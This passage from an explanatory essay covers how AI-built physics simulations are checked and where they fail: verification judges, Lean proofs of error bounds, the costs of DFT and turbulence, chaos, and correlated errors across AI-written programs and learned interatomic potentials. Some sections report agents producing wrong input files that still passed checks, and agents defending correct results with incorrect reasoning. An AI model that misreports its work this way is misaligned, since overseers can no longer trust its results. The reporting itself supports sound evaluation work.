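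Yang used 12 of the 134 cases to design the checks, and another 50 were deliberate attempts to defeat them. The other 72 came from 12 outside scientists, who submitted problems they had already solved in their own research. These 72 cases provide the best evidence, and the Judge raised the success rate on them from 53% to 89%. Yang is the paper's only author and works for the company developing the system, although a coordinator from outside the company ran this part of the test.

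Both remaining silent failures occurred in problems where a system can respond in more than one way. For example, a ruler squeezed from its ends stays straight until the load reaches a certain level, then bows to one side or the other. Near that load, the equations have several solutions, and a code can follow the wrong one with hardly any numerical error.

Yang's error estimates are also valid only if the problem statement, which a language model writes, is correct. In 20 tests designed to confuse it, the model chose incorrect equations four times. The Judge flagged all four because the units were inconsistent or a parameter was unphysical. Leaving out a source of heat or gas would cause neither of these problems, so the Judge could miss it.

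*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) shows how easily a wrong simulation can pass a physics check. The researchers asked a language model to simulate carbon dioxide storage in underground rock, with 2 kilograms injected per second for 1,460 days and none from then until day 3,650. The model's input files specified 5 or 10 kilograms per second and didn't stop the injection on time. At 10 kilograms per second until the last day, the rock would have received 12.5 times the requested amount. The simulation still passed the mass-balance check, because the amount of gas stored matched the amount injected. In another test, the researchers deliberately made the sealing rock above the store as permeable as the storage rock, and that simulation also passed every physics check.

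Their solution was to give the language model less to do. Conventional code with fixed rules calculated starting pressures and well settings, and other code compared the finished input with the request. In 80 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 20 that used the full set of rules produced an acceptable simulation, and none of the other 60 did. This result is impressive, but it covers only two flow problems of a kind that the programmers had anticipated. Comparing the input with the request also doesn't check whether the request describes the real rock.

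A second language model can review the first one's reasoning, but it may approve a coherent but wrong argument. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes agents that got a correct result from a simulation and defended it with incorrect reasoning, in 4 of 20 trials with one model and 3 of 8 with others. The reviewer may also share the first model's mistake.

### How far can proof go?

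A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, including those nobody tested. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that a theorem that passes this check is guaranteed to follow from the axioms of mathematics. Programmers can also write the simulation itself in Lean, as *LeanBET* (2026) does for a standard calculation of a material's surface area, keeping the working code and the proof of its properties together.

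The diffusion rule shows what such a proof can achieve. Leave out the source, write r for D Δt/Δx², and let eᵢ be the difference between the computed and the true concentration in cell i. One time step changes it to

new eᵢ = r eᵢ₋₁ + (1 − 2r) eᵢ + r eᵢ₊₁ + the error added by this step

If r is at most one half, none of the three weights is negative, and they add up to 1. The first three terms are then an average of old errors and can't be larger than the largest of them. So errors accumulate but never multiply, and after a time T the total is at most

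T × ( M Δt/2 + D K Δx²/12 )

Here M is the true solution's largest second derivative in time, and K is its largest fourth derivative in space. Both measure how sharply the solution bends.

For a strip of width 1 with D = 1, a starting concentration of sin(πx), and zero concentration at both edges, M and K are both about 97. With cells 0.01 wide and time steps of 0.00005, we can tell without a reference solution that the error at time 0.1 can't exceed 0.00033. The true concentration in the middle at that time is 0.373.

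A complete proof must also cover rounding, because computers store only a limited number of digits. *FloatLib* (2026) provides verified rules for rounded arithmetic in Lean. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite a proof of the correctness, accuracy and convergence of a program for the Jacobi method, a simple way of solving large sets of linear equations. Many engineering solvers contain a step like this among much other code.

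AI is greatly reducing the effort this work takes. *Formalization of De Giorgi--Nash--Moser Theory in Lean* (2026) quotes a 2025 verdict that nobody could yet formalize non-trivial results about solutions of equations like these. The project then formalized a famous theory about how smooth such solutions are. Language models did much of the work under close supervision, while mathematicians supplied detailed plans and checked that the final formal statements meant what they intended. Agents also helped to write the library behind *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026), which covers a family of equations that includes steady heat flow. Such results help with error bounds, which usually depend on limits such as M and K.

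Some proofs still rely on a calculation outside Lean. In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (2026), Lean checks the mathematical argument but assumes two numerical facts that come from a separate computation with guaranteed bounds. The paper states exactly what Lean does and doesn't check, so a sceptic knows what else to check.

None of this can show that the equation describes the object. If the real strip contains an unknown source of strength 1, the concentration in the middle at time 0.1 is 0.450 instead of the predicted 0.373. The error is then more than 200 times the proven maximum, even though the proof contains no mistake.

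### Where no reference solution exists

Coding, numerical and setup errors are becoming less common. Fan and colleagues report that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, working without help, could set up only about 4.5% of basic fluid-flow problems correctly. On similar problems, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 72% when allowed only enough runs to build a grid and solve once. The newer model had tutorials to read, so the improvement isn't all due to the model. Further progress seems likely, because these errors conflict with something already in the computer, such as the request, the documentation or the mathematics, and an agent can search for such conflicts for hours.

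Errors in the choice of equations are harder to find when nobody has solved the problem before. The galaxy program could be compared with CLASS-PT, but a new material or machine may have no existing code to compare against. An agent then has to rely on exact answers to simplified cases, conservation laws and rough estimates. A capable agent could learn a lot from these checks, since the ones the graphene reactor needed were a division and one extra run. Such checks would reveal equations that contradict known physics, but could easily miss an effect that known physics allows and the equations leave out. A second solver would help only if it included that effect.

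Even with the right equations, a model needs reliable values to put in them. The corrected graphene model takes its deposition rates from estimates based on the literature, and a language model proposed the values for how fast hydrogen strips the graphene away. Chiang and He therefore don't treat the simulated growth rates as predictions. Getting reliable rates, they write, would require measuring growth in the reactor itself, for example with a quartz crystal whose vibration changes as material builds up on it.

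## Could enough intelligence and computing power predict everything from known physical laws?

The growth rates missing from the graphene model follow from how electrons and atomic nuclei attract and repel one another, and physicists have known the laws governing this since the 1920s. A designer with enough skill and computing power could perhaps calculate the rates, along with most other things engineers now measure.

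People who expect very rapid progress from AI often argue in online debates that experiments are mostly a substitute for computation. They say that the laws governing ordinary matter fit on a postcard, and that designing a better engine doesn't require a theory of quantum gravity. On this view, engineers test a heat shield because they can't yet solve the equations for it accurately enough, and an AI with better algorithms and enormous data centres might one day solve them.

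The argument is right about the laws. Its weak points are the cost of solving them and the starting information that any solution needs.

### The cost of an exact answer

Computational physicists who doubt the argument sometimes use the band gap as a test case. A band gap is a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. In principle it follows from a single equation, Schrödinger's:

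ĤΨ = EΨ

Ψ is the wavefunction, which describes all the electrons together. Ĥ represents their motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from one another, and E is the total energy. If a crystal normally has N electrons, its band gap is E(N+1) + E(N−1) − 2E(N), so a physicist would need the crystal's lowest energy with N, N+1 and N−1 electrons.

The repulsion between electrons prevents anyone from treating them one at a time. Suppose a program represents space by 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. The wavefunction of one electron is then a list of 1,000 numbers. Two electrons need a number for every pair of positions, or a million numbers, and N electrons need 1,000ᴺ. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. Their wavefunction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable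 universe.

So physicists approximate. Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point, which depends on only three coordinates no matter how many electrons there are. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody has a usable exact formula for one of its terms, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler effects of electrons on one another. The simplest approximation treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas. It is fast, but it often makes band gaps too small by a factor of two or more. The GW method is much more accurate because it accounts for how the other electrons rearrange when one is added or removed.

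The cost of DFT typically grows as N³ and that of GW as N⁴. If a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with DFT, and 100 minutes with GW, larger samples would take this long:

| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

These programs usually count only the outer electrons, and a cube of silicon less than 4 nanometres wide has 10,000 of them. The slower method also makes errors. In 2006, one of the best GW calculations of the day was wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

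Physicists decide which approximation to trust largely by comparing its results with measurements, or with a more computationally intensive calculation that has agreed well with measurements. The sceptics conclude that a calculation "from first principles" usually relies on earlier experiments, and that nobody can be sure how accurate it will be for an unfamiliar material.

### Is the exact answer necessary?

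The figure of 10⁸⁴ applies to one crude method, which a clever designer would not use. Computer scientists strongly suspect that no algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can quickly find the lowest energy of every possible arrangement of particles. But many real materials are much easier to calculate than the worst cases, and a designer can often choose among them. If engineers can build large quantum computers, those should also make feasible some calculations that are too large for any ordinary computer.

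Optimists point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Predicting how a protein folds is also intractable in general, yet AlphaFold beat every earlier method by a wide margin. Its success is a good reason not to assume that today's best algorithm is the limit. But AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a similar archive for most new materials or for molecular machines that don't exist yet. AlphaFold also relies on comparisons between related natural proteins, so it may do less well on artificial ones.

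Band-gap calculations have improved since 2006. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of GW with two of the best density functionals. The simplest version was only slightly more accurate than the functionals, and a more elaborate one overestimated gaps by about 15%. The most complete version removed that error, and its results were accurate enough to flag questionable measurements, although physicists trust the calculations because they agree with many other experiments.

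Calculations that need less computing power are becoming more accurate too. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, trained a neural network on materials with known band gaps to predict how far a DFT calculation would be from the measured value. On a benchmark of 132 materials, plain DFT was wrong by 1.13 electronvolts (eV) on average, a large error when most gaps in their data lie between 1 and 3 eV. With the correction, the error on materials the network had not seen was 0.48 eV. GW had an error of 0.28 eV across the benchmark but needed at least a thousand times as much computing power. The corrected method is good enough for sorting candidates but not for making a final choice. Among 73 materials with a measured gap in the best range for solar cells, it placed only 31 in that range.

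That network learned from measurements. A more radical approach is to learn the unknown term in DFT from other calculations. Microsoft's Skala does this for molecules, learning from the results of very accurate methods that require too much computation for large systems. According to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), Skala outperforms the best conventional functionals of a more computationally demanding type across a broad range of chemistry, while needing only as much computation as a less demanding one. The original version handled only molecules, but *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extends it to solids and liquids.

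The most impressive test involves carbon monoxide on platinum. Standard functionals predict that the molecule settles in a hollow between several platinum atoms, while experiments find it on top of a single atom. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, trained a functional mostly on calculations that need more computing power, and removed all the data on solid platinum and its surfaces. It still predicted the right position and a bond strength close to the measured value. The functional therefore extrapolated to a new metal, which suggests that such calculations can replace some measurements as training data. The researchers knew the right answer in advance, so a prediction about a surface that nobody has studied would be more convincing.

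Chemical reactions demand particularly accurate energies. The rate of a simple reaction step is roughly proportional to

e^(−B/kT)

where B is the energy barrier that the molecules must cross, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At about 430°C, a typical temperature for making ammonia, kT is 0.06 eV. An error of 0.28 eV in the barrier then changes the rate a hundredfold. Abdallah and colleagues note that the choice between existing approximations can indeed leave predicted rates of ammonia synthesis uncertain by up to a factor of 100. A chemist could find the rate much more precisely by running the reaction.

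### Every swirl in the air

Turbulence is expensive for a different reason. Engineers describe a flow by its Reynolds number,

Re = UL/ν

where U is the speed, L the size of the object and ν the viscosity of the fluid divided by its density. When Re is large, the flow breaks up into swirls, which break up into smaller ones until viscosity smooths them out. The smallest are about L/Re^(3/4) across. A grid fine enough to capture them needs about Re^(3/4) points in each direction, so the total is about

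Re^(9/4)

For the wing of a large airliner, Re is about 10⁸, which gives 10¹⁸ points. Storing the pressure and three components of velocity at each point would take about 32 billion gigabytes. A million AI chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could hold less than 1% of that.

Finer grids also require shorter time steps. The number of steps grows roughly as Re^(3/4), so the total work grows as Re³, or 10²⁴ updates of a single point for the wing. If each update takes 1,000 operations, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster would need 12 days. These estimates ignore constant factors that could easily change them tenfold, but they suggest that an AI with far more computing power than anyone has today could simulate one wing in one flight condition without a turbulence model. It would still need methods that take less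 computation to compare thousands of wings.

How much extra computing helps depends on how fast the cost grows:

| Calculation | Growth in cost | What a thousand times more computing allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full wavefunction, 10 points per direction | 1,000ᴺ | One more electron |
| GW | N⁴ | 5.6 times as many electrons |
| DFT | N³ | 10 times as many electrons |
| Turbulence with every swirl included | Re³ | 10 times the Reynolds number |

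A better algorithm can help more than any amount of extra hardware, as DFT did when it replaced the full wavefunction. Finding one is largely a mathematical problem, and AI is now very good at those. Anthropic (2026) describes a particle physics problem in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the known cases, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for all cases. Another version of GPT-5.2 then derived the formula independently and proved it in about 12 hours. People had chosen the problem and set it up, but newer models are stronger. It would be rash to assume that the growth rates in the table will last, except for those proved unavoidable.

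### Where better measurements hardly help

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is e₀, then after a time t it is about

e₀ × e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit Δ, which happens at time ln(Δ/e₀)/λ. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Another thousandfold improvement adds the same again.

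AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a simplified game in which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius of R = 2 cm, and the gaps between discs are L = 5 cm. If two balls hit the first disc a tiny distance d apart, they meet surfaces whose angles differ by about d/R, because the disc is curved, and they leave in directions that differ by 2d/R. When they reach the next disc, they are 2dL/R = 5d apart. At this rate, an initial difference the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, so one ball may hit a disc that the other misses.

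Here, measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely lets us predict about four more bounces. Below the size of an atom, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents further improvement, however powerful the computer or intelligence, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue from such examples in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that there are low limits on how well even unlimited intelligence could do some tasks. They grant that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact course isn't. This is usually enough for engineers, who need to know the average drag on a wing and the largest loads it will meet, but not where each swirl of air will be. The exceptions are systems whose statistics shift unpredictably, or that can settle into several patterns depending on how they start. A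 wing close to stalling can behave like this.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would also rule out human planning, yet people make plans in a chaotic world. A designer can also suppress chaos. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a sensible person would ask an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. These replies are persuasive for most machines, because the designer can choose what to build, but they help less with forecasting the weather.

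### What the laws leave out

The laws of physics describe how things change from a given starting point, but they don't specify the starting point. Even a perfect solution of Schrödinger's equation can't tell us how well a block of silicon conducts electricity unless we know what else is in the block. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus makes silicon conduct more than a million times better at room temperature.

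Strength depends on the individual object too. In a brittle material such as glass, a crack of depth a starts to spread when the stress reaches roughly

√(2Yγ / πa)

where Y is the stiffness of the material and γ the energy needed to create a square metre of new surface. With typical values for glass, a crack one thousandth of a millimetre deep spreads at about 210 megapascals, and one a tenth of a millimetre deep at about 21. The formula is a century old and the material constants are in textbooks. But whether a particular pane will hold depends on its deepest scratch, and somebody has to look for that. Friction is similar, since a trace of grease or a thin layer of oxide can change it greatly.

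Even a material's band gap can vary between samples and measurements. Carvalho and colleagues found more than one published measurement for 249 of the 752 materials in their main collection. For these materials, the highest and lowest values typically differed by 0.20 eV, about a tenth of an ordinary gap, partly because experimenters had prepared their samples differently or measured them under different conditions. Standard calculations leave out most of these differences, including defects and the effect of temperature. To predict the gap of such a material to within 1%, a theorist would first need to know which sample was meant.

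A designer could try to compute these details by simulating the factory as well. But someone would still have to measure the impurities in the raw materials, the temperatures in the furnace and the wear on the tools for that simulation. These measurements can replace more expensive tests, though. For example, scanning every part for cracks and calculating its strength may cost far less than breaking hundreds of parts.

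Safety margins also reduce the need for detail. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% with its surroundings, a machine that supplies 10% more than the average will work without an exact calculation. But the designer has to know that the variation is 5% and not 50%, and may have to measure it in a laboratory if the material is unfamiliar.

### How much can a designer learn from existing data?

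A superhuman designer might need fewer new measurements because it could learn more from old ones. The best-known statement of this idea is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and scientists as gifted as Einstein are common. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After six weeks, the roughly 4 million bits received form a picture of another universe. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and physicists use the pictures to work out most of that universe's laws of motion.

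Yudkowsky argues that scientists extract only a tiny part of the information in their data. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky himself states a mathematical limit on such feats. On average, one bit of data can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. So 20 bits can at best single out one possibility among about a million equally likely ones. This limit still allows a lot, because the basic equations of physics might fit into a kilobyte (8,000 bits), while a single photograph can contain millions of bits.

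But most of those bits concern other things, such as the colour of the apple. The computational physicist who writes as titotal makes this the centre of a reply. Newton's law says that masses attract each other, so consider two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm²/r² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons

where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of each apple and r the distance between them. In a video lasting one second, this force would move each apple by about a tenth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. So the video appears to show that apples don't attract each other at all.

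The downward fall also has several possible explanations. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the AI would have to suppose that an object some 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lies just out of view. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal points out, nobody performs that experiment by accident. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's essay are computer graphics made with software that contained neither theory of gravity, so an AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

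Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he claimed only that the AI would think of the theory, not that it could confirm it. They add that general relativity may look simple to a mind used to curved geometry. That seems a reasonable defence of his original sentence. But an engineering designer with a long list of explanations that includes the right one still has to find out which is true, and sometimes the most efficient way will be a physical experiment, such as a modern equivalent of Cavendish's balance.

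The three-frame case is also far harder than anything a real AI would face, as titotal acknowledges. An AI today can look up the laws of physics and read millions of papers, and much of what it needs may be scattered among them. Materials scientists already use software to collect such data. One collection that Carvalho and colleagues used contains about 100,000 band-gap records, most of which a program extracted from the text of articles.

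More data did not make their network better. When they added less reliable records to expand the data from 752 to 3,619 materials, the network explained only 26% of the variation in the DFT errors, down from 49%. Part of the drop probably came from testing the network against less reliable answers. A more capable reader could surely spot many of the bad records and repair some. But the records don't include which of two kinds of band gap the experimenters measured. If that isn't in the original article either, and nobody kept the sample, the only way to be certain may be to make another one and measure it.

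## Would several AI-built simulators share the same blind spots?

An engineer who lacks a measurement can still compare predictions from several simulators. AI makes this much easier, because agents can write ten simulators in less time than a human team once needed for one. If all ten give the same answer, how much she should trust it depends on how often the simulators are wrong together.

### How much a second model helps

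Two models are independent if the failure of one on a given case leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. If each model fails on a fraction p of cases, both fail on a fraction

p² + φ p (1 − p)

where φ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same cases. For models that each fail on 1% of cases:

| Correlation | Both fail | Compared with independence |
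|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times as often |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 times as often |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times as often |

Suppose that two models each fail 1% of the time, and that they always give the same wrong answer when both fail. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, agreement between them lowers the chance of an error to about 0.31%. This reduction is useful, but an engineer who assumed that the failures were independent would have put the chance at 0.01%.

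Models can share failures without copying from one another. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, and each model independently has a 50% chance of failing on each hard case but never fails on the rest. Each model then fails on 1% of all cases. Two models both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, or 0.5% of all cases, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all cases. A majority vote doesn't help, because the majority is wrong on half the hard cases whether three models vote or 101. The vote therefore fails on 1% of all cases, the same as a single model.

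### Separately written programs

Software engineers tried this idea long before AI could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the machine acts on the answer most of the programs give. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more.

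The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had worked separately, yet the same faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that programs may share faults because some parts of a problem are harder than others, or because testing removes the one-off mistakes and leaves the common ones. They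 caution that they studied one small program, and that N-version programming may still be useful.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

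The most common mistake was in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If two points are 10 units apart and a third is 1 unit to the side of the midpoint between them, all three fit in a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. Programs in all three languages contained this mistake.

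Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for the groups. A shared mistake could explain the remaining failures. Eighteen of the 48 programs had each failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. If those 18 shared one mistake, 31% of all groups would include at least two of them, and the wrong answer would have a majority. In fact, 32% of the groups failed on at least one input.

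The gain was smaller on a wider range of tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

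Engineers can't easily prove that a particular set of programs fails independently. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 100 million runs. A correlation of 0.001 between their failures would make joint failures 11 times as common, yet a million tests would probably still show none. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

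### Language models choose the same wrong answers

AI-written programs probably share errors partly because the models that write them make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both erred would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, but they did so 60% of the time. In another collection, with answers from more models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

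A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Such figures may overstate the problem. If the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons for the shared mistakes it found. A higher correlation can also go with fewer joint failures. Two models that each fail on 0.1% of cases, with a correlation of 0.8, fail together on 0.08% of cases, about a quarter as often as two that each fail on 1%, with a correlation of 0.3. The first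 pair is safer, although comparing its two models adds very little protection.

Differences in how language models write seem to predict shared errors better than differences in what their answers mean. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed text from pairs of models together, because similar writing patterns make the combined file smaller. Among 38 models, the pairs with the most different patterns shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their answers had almost no relation to the number of errors they shared.

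A shared mistake does the most harm when the check contains it too. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a program that passed a separately generated test of its output because both contained the same faulty calculation. Orion's engineers had a similar problem with physical testing, where their ground tests and their model missed the same cracking.

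### Learned models of atomic forces

In materials science, a whole family of learned simulators has acquired common blind spots. An interatomic potential is a formula for the energy E of a group of atoms, given their types and positions. The force on an atom is

F = −∂E/∂x

or the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves. A program moves every atom a tiny step under these forces, recalculates them, and repeats. In a learned potential, a neural network supplies E. "Universal" potentials cover most of the periodic table, and their developers train them on up to hundreds of millions of calculations with density functional theory (DFT), because exact quantum calculations are out of reach.

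Most of those calculations use the same approximation, called PBE, and many come from the same few databases. Potentials trained on them inherit PBE's errors. For example, PBE leaves out the weak van der Waals attraction between the sheets of a layered material, so it overestimates the material's volume, as Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*.

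*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared six universal potentials with laboratory data on about 1,500 minerals. Two completed every simulation, and two failed on more than 85%. Errors early in a run did little to predict failure. Even the best potential had density errors above the 2 to 3% that practical work can tolerate. Two newer potentials, trained on far more data, also completed every simulation, but their density errors were 5.3% and 6.9%.

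All six potentials predicted the lengths of bonds with oxygen well, but they were generally worse on pairs of elements that rarely appeared in a widely used training database, which consists mostly of oxides. Agreement among the six therefore deserves more trust for an oxide than for a compound of rarer pairs. Some of the error came from sources other than PBE. On ten minerals that Mannan and colleagues checked, the potentials' densities were wrong by 5.2% on average and those from DFT by 2.5%.

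Universal potentials also shared a weakness at high pressure. Loew and colleagues used DFT to calculate the properties of 190,000 materials at up to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. They tested eight universal potentials against the results for a sample of these materials, and the energy errors of all eight grew by factors of 7 to 28. They then fine-tuned two of the potentials on other materials from the collection. The table gives average errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

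| Potential | No pressure | 75 gigapascals | 150 gigapascals |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet (an early model) | 33.8 | 191.9 | 346.8 |
| ORB-v3 | 4.7 | 39.9 | 113.8 |
| MatterSim | 11.1 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MatterSim, fine-tuned | 73.5 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| eSEN | 4.1 | 22.6 | 41.7 |
| eSEN, fine-tuned | 24.6 | 24.8 | 32.4 |

Fine-tuning repaired much of the loss at high pressure but made the energy predictions at ordinary pressure six or seven times worse, because the networks partly lost what they had learned before. Mixing old examples into the new training should reduce this. The missing high-pressure examples could be computed, but they also came from PBE, so training on them could only bring the networks closer to PBE, whether or not PBE is accurate for real materials at such pressures.

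### Why disagreement is better evidence than agreement

Write the prediction of model number i as

truth + a + bᵢ

where a is an error common to all the models and bᵢ is the model's own. The difference between two predictions is b₁ − b₂. The common error has cancelled, so comparing the models can't reveal it. If the individual errors are independent and have a typical size σ, the average of N models has an expected squared error of

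a² + σ²/N

If the models share an error a of 5%, and their independent errors have a standard deviation σ of 2%, the average of 100 models is about 5% wrong. But an engineer who judged its accuracy from the spread of the predictions would estimate its error at only 0.2%. Disagreement between models is much stronger evidence, because if two predictions of the same quantity differ by 10% of its true value, at least one must be wrong by 5% or more, whatever the models have in common.

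*How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, October 2026) tested 14 universal potentials on 1.45 million structures, nearly all alloys, from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the potentials had trained on. Potentials trained on the same data made more similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.40 for those trained on different data. To find errors in AFLOW, Hart and Pursley looked for structures on which eight potentials agreed closely but AFLOW gave a very different energy. After correcting for differences in convention, they were left with 10,861.

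A third database, Alexandria, contained 3,794 of these structures and supported the potentials in 83% of cases. Some of the potentials had been trained on Alexandria, but the figure was still 80% when Hart and Pursley repeated the test with six older ones, of which one had been trained on part of Alexandria and the rest on none of it. In the other 643 cases of the main test, the potentials shared an error, often in structures containing metals such as platinum and iridium.

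Hart and Pursley warn that an apparent failure can be an error in the benchmark, and that a good score can come from following the benchmark's conventions. In their test, agreement among the potentials was fairly good evidence of what a careful PBE calculation would give, but it was no evidence that PBE is right, because AFLOW, Alexandria and the potentials' main training sets all rely on PBE.

### Making the models differ

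An ensemble of models can give a good estimate of its own error when that error is judged against other calculations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), the range of predictions from 500 models failed to include the reference energy in only 2.1% of cases, but the reference energies were themselves calculated rather than measured.

Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (*Errors that matter*, 2026) trained networks on five quantum approximations, three of them from the PBE family, to estimate the error against reality. They then used experimental data on 222 molecules and 44 solids to set each network's weight and the spread of the combined predictions. On 21 liquids not used in this calibration, the spread was a useful guide to the error against experiment.

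The five networks still shared a blind spot. Each ignored atoms more than 4.5 ångströms apart (less than half a billionth of a metre), so the simulated noble gases did not form solids. Real ones do, and comparison with experiment exposed the error at once. Kellner and colleagues dropped those cases before the final calibration.

Training simulators on different data can also help them avoid sharing blind spots. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) found that three potentials from different developers did poorly on alkali metals such as sodium. Two others did better, including one trained on a new dataset of pure elements.

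But new training data can carry over the bias of the simulator that generated it. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, adapted a universal potential to a liquid unlike anything in its training data. They first used the original potential to generate 50 arrangements of atoms, calculated the energies and forces with DFT, and fine-tuned the potential on the results. In a second trial, they fine-tuned after each batch of about ten arrangements and used the corrected potential to generate the next batch. On separate test cases, the energy error was 10.2 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom with the first method and 5.8 with the second. Models from the first method also produced fictitious chemical reactions. The DFT calculations were equally good in both trials, but simulations with the uncorrected potential had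 never reached some of the arrangements that mattered. An AI that generates its own training cases with a flawed simulator could easily have the same problem.

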